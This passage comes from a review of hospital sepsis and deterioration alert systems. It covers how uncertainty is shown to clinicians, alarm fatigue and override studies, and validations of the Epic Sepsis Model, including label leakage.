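| Trend | 8% at noon, 20% now | Whether the patient changed or a new test result arrived |
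| Contributing factors | Fast pulse, low blood pressure | Measurements that nobody has taken |
| Not enough data | No score; temperature and lactate missing | Whether the patient looks ill |

Clinicians don't necessarily find intervals a useful way to show uncertainty. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses rated graphs of a model's output. They gave mixed ratings to plain predictions and poor ones to simple intervals, which they found unclear. One nurse commented that intervals from a conformal method would be a good basis for decisions, but she also wanted to see the factors behind them. These are opinions, and a nurse who likes a graph may not act differently because of it.

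An AI's stated confidence may also have little influence on doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists rated their confidence in their own diagnoses. When they could see how certain the AI was, their ratings were 7.82 if it was confident and 7.69 if it was uncertain. When they couldn't, the ratings were 7.54 and 7.47.

### Tests that recorded decisions

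*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of an "uncertain" message. Like Jabbour's earlier experiment with biased models, it used written cases of acute respiratory failure. The 259 clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After three cases without AI, half of them saw all of a model's predictions, including wrong ones. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. This second group first had to confirm they understood that the message could appear whether or not the model had predicted the condition.

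The results cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | "The model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong predictions. They apparently took the message to mean the condition was absent, or thought more about the conditions whose predictions they could see. Misses rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that experience with these tools helps, although the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians.

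Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the change. The model also withheld one answer while showing others, whereas COMPOSER's "indeterminate" result replaces its only answer. Even so, the experiment undermines a common assumption in simulations of such systems that clinicians told "no prediction" decide as they would have without any software; a nurse could, for example, read "indeterminate" as "probably fine".

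Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested a screen that showed how each patient's risk was changing on an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward in Virginia. Across 10,422 randomly assigned inpatient visits, the display didn't reduce deterioration. Patients with a large spike in risk stayed in hospital twice as long on average, so the scores did carry information. But the trial didn't require clinicians to respond to the display in any particular way, and they moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display. Sicker patients tended to move into those beds, which weakened the comparison. Keim-Malpass and colleagues recommend designing future displays with more attention to how clinicians interpret them and communicate about them.

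*Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* compared 111 days before and after a 30-bed unit introduced coloured icons as alerts. Patients were not treated sooner after the change. Charge nurses acknowledged 18.6% of the alerts, and most said they would prefer interruptive ones. However, staff in both periods had typically acted several hours before the alert, so a more prominent icon might not have led to earlier treatment either.

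Most of the evidence on contributing factors comes from medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured an effect on decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnoses. Some of these compared doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither, so the prediction alone could have produced the gain.

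Other experiments on decisions also show clinicians one patient at a time. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) asks critical care physicians to choose a treatment after seeing one treatment labelled as recommended, several labelled as options to consider, or several labelled as options to avoid. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) uses simulated resuscitations with a countdown clock. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* gives some clinicians an absolute prognosis and others a prognosis relative to a reference, which is closer to comparing a probability with a rank. However, its patients have advanced lung cancer and the decisions concern palliative care. None of these designs can show whether displaying an interval, a rank or "not enough data" changes which patient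 a nurse visits first.

### An "uncertain" message also takes time

COMPOSER's figures indicate how much work such messages could create. In the emergency departments, about 15% of hourly records from patients without sepsis were indeterminate. If each of these produced a message, a 20-bed department would get about three an hour, compared with fewer than one false alarm.

Few of those messages would lead a nurse to a patient with sepsis. COMPOSER was about half as likely to return an indeterminate result in the hours before sepsis as in other hours, so an indeterminate result was mild evidence against sepsis. If the same held in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, where the average risk is 2%, a patient with an indeterminate result would have a risk of about 1%. Flagged patients have a risk of 14%, so a nurse who visited a patient with an indeterminate result instead of a flagged one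 would be about 14 times less likely to find somebody deteriorating.

That calculation may be too reassuring, because Shashikumar and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a patient nobody examines may never get those orders. Still, the calculation suggests that "uncertain" shouldn't trigger the same response as "high risk". *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which concerns language models that diagnose patients, usefully distinguishes asking for more information from handing the case to a clinician. If a temperature is missing, a healthcare assistant can take it in a couple of minutes. If the record is complete but unlike anything in the training data, another measurement may not help, and the patient needs a clinician's judgement.

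### Tiers, lockouts and alert budgets

In a tiered system, the staff time a response takes depends on what is known about the patient. The system could page the response nurse about a high risk, add missing measurements to the ward's next round of vital signs, and put complete but unfamiliar records on a list for a senior nurse to review at set times. COMPOSER-LLM adds a tier that takes no staff time, in which the software rechecks the case before alerting anyone.

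Tiers work only if staff carry out the response assigned to each tier. *The efficacy of the current adult observation chart* audited 194 patients' charts in Birmingham, England, in the winter of 2012. After a single "amber" observation, staff increased the frequency of checks for 67% of patients but recorded any other action for only 21%. They recorded an action after 3 of 11 "red" observations. Some staff may have acted without recording it.

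A lockout is a fixed pause after an alert, like the six hours at Duke. COMPOSER's developers also used a six-hour lockout when they calculated the system's accuracy. Hysteresis is an alternative that depends on the patient's condition rather than elapsed time. It keeps an alert on until the score has fallen well below the threshold, and only then allows a new one.

An alert budget is a limit on the number of alerts, and the alert threshold is set to stay within it. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies workload limits to deterioration alerts. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) works through an alert policy for low blood pressure during surgery, using records of 3,423 operations in Seoul.

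Zhao's model forecasts a patient's hypotension burden over the next 15 minutes, which combines how far mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mmHg with how long it stays there. Four minutes at 60 mmHg make a burden of 20 mmHg-minutes. Every five minutes, the model estimates a level that the burden should exceed only one time in ten and uses it as the alert score. Zhao tried three rules for turning the score into alerts. For each rule, he used one group of patients to find the threshold that caught the most hypotensive episodes with no more than 0.25 unmatched alerts an hour. An alert was unmatched if no episode occurred during it or in the next 15 minutes. He then applied these thresholds, unchanged, to new patients.

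| Rule | Episodes caught | Alerts that gave early warning | Unmatched alerts per hour | All alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when the score crosses the threshold | 10.9% | 8.2% | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Wait for two high scores in a row | 16.3% | 14.0% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Stay on until the score falls below half the threshold | 13.1% | 11.0% | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The rule that waits for a second high score caught the most episodes with the fewest total alerts. It caught more partly because it used more of the budget, but a larger share of its alerts were also useful. Waiting adds a five-minute delay, which matters because the median warning for the episodes it caught was only six minutes. All three rules stayed within the budget and missed more than 80% of episodes.

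The forecasts were well calibrated. The burden stayed at or below the stated level about 91% of the time, close to the intended 90%. A much simpler forecast, which assumed the current pressure would continue and added a fixed margin, did equally well on this check but caught at most 1.9% of episodes under the same budget. A hospital therefore can't judge an alert's usefulness from the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates alone.

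Zhao's budget counts only unmatched alerts, but an anaesthetist also has to deal with repeats and alerts that come when the pressure is already low, which together made up about half of all alerts. A ward budget would need to count every message that takes up staff time, including requests for missing data.

Missing data can also cancel an alert. In Zhao's rules, a gap in the readings switches off any active alert and restarts the count of high scores. On a ward, the same rule would remove the warning from a high-risk patient whose monitor had come loose, unless the gap also created a task for staff to check the patient.

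## What observers and staff report from the wards

Bedside monitors were sounding false alarms long before hospitals had predictive models. They go off when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a set limit, and much of the evidence on alarm fatigue in real wards comes from watching nurses respond to them. Predictive alerts are much rarer and usually require a fuller assessment, so findings about monitors only partly apply to them.

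### Counting alarms

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

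Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded tracings and found that 89% were false. Of the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The hospital had also added to the noise by making atrial fibrillation alarms audible, though the manufacturer had set them to appear as silent messages. Patients who were always in that rhythm set them off repeatedly.

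Drew and colleagues studied the alarms nurses were exposed to but not how the nurses responded, so it's unclear from these numbers whether the noise made anyone slower.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of the effects of alerts from wearable sensors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, 14 reported positive ones and 4 were mixed. In some studies, staff switched alarms off or avoided using them because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. This tally gives a small pilot the same weight as a large trial, so it shows that the complaint is common but does not measure how much harm the alerts do.

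### Slower responses after needless alarms

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Christopher Bonafide and colleagues put cameras in the rooms of 40 patients at a Philadelphia children's hospital. They timed how long 36 nurses took to enter the room, or look through a window, when an alarm sounded and no clinician was inside. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 13% of alarms were actionable, compared with 1% on the general ward.

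The table shows how response times varied with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
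| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, both the quicker and the slower responses took longer. On the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms about as quickly as before, even after 80 needless ones, but a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. An average would hide this difference, and the long delays are the dangerous ones. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

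Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could a busy shift. If a nurse is held up with another patient, a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until she arrives to reattach it, so her delay causes more alarms. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. They also sought out nurses whose patients had the most alarms.

A nurse may also have learned that one child's alarms seldom signal a real problem, which is closer to good judgement than to fatigue. The alarm texts on her phone gave only a room number and the word "monitor", so the child's recent history was often the best information she had.

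A second, larger video study, covering 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours, supports the idea that nurses distinguish between alarms. Its analysis could consider several influences at once. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They were quicker if they had only one patient, had less than a year's experience, or were looking after a child with no family in the room. They became slightly slower with each hour of the shift.

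The hospital concludes that its nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. That is plausible, though actionable alarms are so rare that the one-minute figure probably comes from only a few. The conclusion also gives little reason to expect nurses to respond quickly to predictive alerts, which are most useful when a patient does not yet look ill and the nurse has no other reason to hurry.

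### Repetition and workload

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it without doing what it recommends. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined overrides by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for overdue vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

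Clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder they received per visit, and by a further 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

If each additional reminder per visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept any given one, sending two instead of one would raise the number accepted by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). A third would add only another 5%, and a fourth would lower the total. The median clinician in the study received 3.2. But the drop in acceptance may have another cause. The study compared different clinicians, and those who received many reminders may have had complicated patients whom standard advice fitted badly.

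Ancker and colleagues also looked at whether clinicians responded less to new reminders over time. Of the six reminders they could follow, only one had an acceptance rate that peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out such a decline in general.

The finding on workload doesn't contradict the laboratory result that students ignored more alarms when they had a third task, because yearly totals don't measure how busy a clinician was when a particular alert appeared. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German survey from 2025, has a similar limitation. Among its 70 intensive care nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report clearly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence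 against fatigue that builds up with total exposure, since a sample of that size could miss a moderate difference.

Reducing repeated alerts is the most promising way for a hospital to lower overrides. After clinicians in New York had overridden an alert once, they overrode 88% of repeated reminders and 99.9% of repeated drug warnings for the same patient. A doctor who has already decided that two drugs are safe together for a patient has little reason to reconsider when the same warning comes back.

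### Sepsis alerts on the ward

At the University of Michigan's children's hospital, repeats made up about half of all sepsis alerts in intensive care. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) tracked the alerts over two three-month periods. The software scored vital signs and, when the score was high, prompted the bedside nurse to answer seven questions. If the answers suggested sepsis, the system called the doctor or nurse practitioner to a "huddle" at the bedside.

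| | Winter 2019–20 | Winter 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 895 | 925 |
| Share that were repeats | 54% | 51% |
| Questionnaires completed | 503 | 532 |
| Huddles | 40 | 12 |

Sears and colleagues judged that alerts fired more than twice as often as desirable, partly because of the system's design. A nurse who needed more time could silence an alert for 20 minutes, but it returned until she had filled in the form. After 15 minutes, the system also began notifying the charge nurse. Routine breathing treatments caused 12–15% of the alerts. In one case, the record showed a heart rate of 531 during vibrating-vest therapy, which loosens mucus in the lungs.

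Staff still valued the last step, the huddle. In a survey, 72% of the nurses who replied said it benefited patients. Fewer than half of the eligible doctors and nurse practitioners replied. Of the 39 who did, 82% said the huddle usually came after the team had already recognised sepsis, yet 44% said it changed care. The fall from 40 huddles to 12 is harder to interpret, because nurses may have become less willing to report concern, or fewer children may have had sepsis.

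A large academic health system in Minnesota tried to improve sepsis care by putting a short training lesson inside its sepsis alert. *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of nursing units received the lesson at different times, in random order. The alert fired more than 30,000 times during the study, but staff viewed the lesson 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

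The trial shows that an interruptive alert is a poor place for teaching, but the lesson had too few views to test whether it was any good. The result doesn't mean that nurses ignored the alert 99.9% of the time, because a nurse who is worried about a patient has more urgent things to do than open a lesson.

### When an override is the right decision

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described refusing an order that followed a sepsis flag. The flag was for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys could not have cleared the fluid and it might have filled her lungs. A doctor intervened and chose a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

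A log of alert responses could record Hart's refusal as noncompliance. The alert may even have been right about sepsis, since the standard treatment was what endangered this patient. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment, but any count of overrides has the same ambiguity.

The largest dataset on this comes from TREWS, the sepsis alert that Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals. It prompts a physician or other senior clinician to record whether the patient currently has sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, report that clinicians recorded an answer for 89% of the 31,591 patients with alerts over two years, and for 73% within three hours. With earlier systems, clinicians typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts, or dedicated staff were needed to review them.

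Clinicians often answered an alert without agreeing with it. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated and dismissed the alert in the other 62%. The published figures allow a rough comparison of these decisions with what the records later showed.

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Records later met sepsis criteria | 5,388 | about 2,200 |
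| Records did not | about 5,300 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians dismissed 62% of the alerts, and about 87% of those dismissals were correct by the sepsis criteria. If every dismissal were counted as an override, the rate could be mistaken for alarm fatigue. Dismissing fewer alerts would have made the override rate look better, but many more patients without sepsis might have received antibiotics.

The table probably overstates the clinicians' accuracy, because confirming sepsis leads to treatment and tests that can help a case meet the criteria. But some patients whose alerts they dismissed may have developed sepsis only later, so the dismissal could have been right at the time.

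The roughly 2,200 dismissals in the top row matter most, and an override rate can't distinguish them from the rest. Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 patients with sepsis who had a prompt evaluation and a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed the alerts for 712 of them, or 29%. Dismissal was more likely in the evening and at night, when the patient lacked typical signs of sepsis, and when the patient was severely ill in general. An alert could add the most in those unclear cases.

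### Why TREWS drew more responses

TREWS flagged about 7% of hospital visits, and a quarter of the flagged patients met the sepsis criteria. Henry and colleagues think clinicians were encouraged to respond by this accuracy, the low number of alerts, and being able to see supporting information in the ordinary patient record. They had no comparison hospital with a noisier version of the system, so they can't separate these explanations. One of them, Suchi Saria, is affiliated with Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

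Even so, two results from TREWS suggest that alert fatigue is not inevitable. Clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were about 22% more likely to evaluate the next one promptly, the opposite of what we would expect if alerts simply desensitised them. Part of this difference may be because clinicians who like the system respond to more of its alerts. Clinicians in the emergency department, where most first alerts occurred, also responded more readily than those elsewhere.

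Clinicians were still less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when there had been many in the previous 24 hours, but a high number of admissions had no clear effect. Similarly, in New York, the number of reminders predicted overrides and the number of patients did not. TREWS shows that most of a hospital's clinicians can keep responding for two years when alerts are infrequent.

### Deciding whether to believe an alert

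Clinicians judge an alert mainly by comparing it with the patient and with their memory of earlier alerts. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses who worked with the Sepsis Watch model at Duke. The nurses, who watched the model's lists and saw many of its successes, mostly thought it was accurate. The physicians trusted it less, and remembered patients who went to intensive care without any call from the Sepsis Watch nurse, and calls about patients who turned out to have lung disease.

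One physician noticed that he reliably got a call about an hour after ordering blood cultures. He had ordered them because he already suspected infection, so he learned nothing from the call. A model that uses clinicians' orders as inputs can score well in tests and still irritate clinicians by repeating what they already suspect. Several physicians asked to be told about sepsis cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had flagged, because they rarely saw its successes.

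A warning can seem wrong because it comes early. A Sepsis Watch nurse complained that physicians declined to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, even though the purpose of the system was to let them act before those signs changed. The physicians had no easy way to tell an early warning from a false one.

Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, reviewed 50 studies of what health workers think about sepsis care. Their complaints about electronic alerts were familiar: false positives, low precision and algorithms they could not understand. Staff trusted a system more if they had used it themselves, knew how it worked or heard colleagues recommend it. They found predictions most useful when the clinical picture was unclear and the alert came with a specific action, such as taking blood.

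In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a chart for another purpose. One participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. A survey that measured only alert fatigue could therefore give a poor alert system a good score.

### A reason to call for help

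When a nurse already suspects that something is wrong, an alert can make it easier for her to persuade somebody else. The studies that Draeger and colleagues reviewed describe nurses who were unsure of the chain of command, could not start treatment without a doctor's order, or had trouble reaching a doctor. Some staff valued a prediction because it gave them grounds to call the emergency team, and they thought it helped junior colleagues most.

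An alert could bring the doctor an hour sooner even if the nurse was already worried. This benefit would be hard to find in a test of accuracy, because an analyst might conclude that the alert added no information. How often alerts bring doctors sooner in this way is unknown, because interviews provide examples, not rates.

Nurses also use monitoring to decide whom to see first. For *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* (2026), Edwards, Edmundson and colleagues interviewed eight staff and twelve patients on a 19-bed surgical ward in England, where a screen at the nurses' station showed readings from wearable sensors. One nurse said that seeing the numbers could move a patient to the top of her list. An alarm also brought staff to a patient who was getting out of bed, and a support worker thought they had probably prevented a fall.

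Staff and patients insisted that the screen should not replace visits. The ward was part of a trial that hid the readings of half its participants, so only some patients could move up a nurse's list because of their readings. The interviews do not show whether the others waited longer.

### The nurses who carried the alerts at Duke

Rapid response nurses relay Sepsis Watch alerts to physicians by telephone. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish reports on the system's development, which she followed through about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. In a later report, *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins argue that the new system broke established working relationships and that the nurses repaired them. Nurses were now calling senior physicians, often strangers, about patients the physicians had seen but the nurses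 had not.

Sandhu and colleagues report that the nurses developed techniques for calling physicians, such as grouping several patients into one call, avoiding shift changes, and asking whether it was a good time to talk. Many mentioned a detail from the chart early on to show that they had read it. One nurse said she did not argue if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis. Elish and Watkins call part of this work emotional labour and say that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue it.

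Physicians said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a call, and that calls caused less alarm fatigue. But one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Duke later stopped requiring calls when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treating it. Nurses who felt uneasy about calling with little information sometimes waited for more results to appear in the chart, which shortened the early warning.

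The arrangement shifts attention in ways that an alert count doesn't measure. One physician said that Sepsis Watch had made her more vigilant about sepsis in general, as if the nurses upstairs were watching her. That could help patients the model had missed. A nurse preferred the screen to walking around the unit turning and cleaning patients and "putting out fires". While a nurse is at the screen, someone else has to do that work or the patients have to wait.

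These accounts come from a small group at one hospital, and four of the fifteen people in the interview study had helped design the system. The accounts are better evidence about what the work involves than about whether most staff approve of it.

### Who does the extra work and who takes the blame

When Sepsis Watch began, some physicians asked the nurses whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. They feared that if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis, the record of the call could be used against them. That fear gives a physician a reason to treat when in doubt, whatever the patient's risk. Physicians also asked the nurses to explain the scores, which was difficult because the software gave no explanation for them.

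National Nurses United's *Risky Business* reports an early 2024 survey of 2,300 members of the union, the largest for nurses in the US. About half said that their hospitals used algorithms to measure acuity, meaning how much care each patient needs. About two-thirds said that the computer's measurement did not match their own assessment, though a mismatch doesn't show which was right. The union was campaigning at the time for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and its members may not be typical of nurses. Acuity scores are also a different tool from sepsis alerts.

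The union has also warned, 404 Media reported, that nurses will have to answer "excessive, if not faulty, alerts" while overlooking other patients who are getting worse. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that, by his estimate, half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. He said that policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions, and that it continuously tests and monitors the tools.

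If Mitchell's estimate is right, the alerts are unusually accurate. One needless check for each needed one is far better than the six in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, and few hospitals would raise the alert threshold at that rate. But his complaint can still be justified, because a policy of evaluating every alert takes away the nurse's freedom to decide that a patient she is already treating needs her more.

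Nurses at UC Davis doubted the accuracy of a wearable sensor called BioButton, and the hospital's own evaluation was consistent with their doubts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the device sent vague notices of changed vital signs and that nurses noticed the sickest patients before the device flagged them. The hospital tried BioButton for about a year alongside its existing monitors, found no clear advantage and stopped using it.

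## Tests of deployed models against patient records

Health systems commonly switch on sepsis software without first testing it on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). To test a model, analysts usually go back through the records, identify which patients developed sepsis, and count how many of them the model flagged. The result depends heavily on how they define sepsis and which of a patient's many scores they count.

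### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. The researchers used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

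The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Unflagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value is 843 out of 6,971, or 12%, so staff would check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. That is close to the 14% in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, but that system caught 80% of the patients who needed help, while Epic's caught 33%. The average rate of sepsis was 6.6%. It was 12% among patients with an alert and still 5.4% among those without one.

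These figures assume one check per stay. If staff reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis beginning within the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183 most, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of these patients. The 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions incorrectly describes them as 7% of those whom clinicians missed.

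Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. Epic said that such a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, and that nurses and attending physicians should have a higher one. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

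A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already misses, and the AUC would still be 0.63. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. By the cost rule, answering 38 alerts to reach one of them is worthwhile if the benefit of that visit is more than 37 times the harm of a needless one. Some hospitals might accept that ratio for a condition as dangerous as sepsis, if their staff had the time.

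A later study compared the Epic model with SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA at five hospitals. TechTarget reported that the Epic model was more accurate at higher thresholds but gave less timely warnings and missed more cases. This time Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the alerts were late because the study used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did. Both of Epic's objections may be fair, but lowering the threshold to get earlier alerts will also produce more false ones.

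### Who counts as having sepsis

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic's developers used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and treated the time a clinician intervened as its onset. Singh said the developers had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

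Billing practices vary between hospitals, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may have no billing code for it. A test based on billing codes would not count that patient as a miss. The Michigan researchers instead used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or health systems.

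### Scores from after doctors had acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much of the first model's accuracy came from scores it produced after doctors suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

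| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so staff learned nothing from an alert at that stage. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

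Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, because the model's inputs contain traces of the outcome it is supposed to predict. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics and a blood culture. The score rises past the threshold, and a nurse responds to an alert about a patient the doctor is already treating. A patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis has no such orders to raise the score.

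The percentages imply that the model flagged about 2,980 of the 3,766 patients with sepsis at some point, but only about 750 of them before they met the criteria or a doctor acted. About three-quarters of its correct detections therefore came after one of those events. Some of these late alerts could still help. A lactate test was the first order in 47% of stays, and a doctor who has ordered one may not yet have decided to give antibiotics.

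Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that her team suspected the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. The results for individual orders fit this explanation. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, and excluding scores generated after that order lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Excluding scores generated after an order for fluids lowered it only to 0.61.

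Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole decline, though. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, so leakage may account for less than half of the Epic model's decline. Any model also has less information to use early in a stay.

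The method may also understate the performance of both models. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave them a long time to reach a high score by chance, while half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. This imbalance could help explain why an AUC fell below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

Even an alert before the official onset of sepsis may be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the 2016 definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3). An alert three hours before the patient met that definition would therefore come four hours after they would have started treatment. But all eight patients had sepsis, and the clinicians might be slower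 to treat on a ward, where most patients with similar signs do not have it.

### Epic's second model

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including those of emergency patients who went home. At each site, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

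| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
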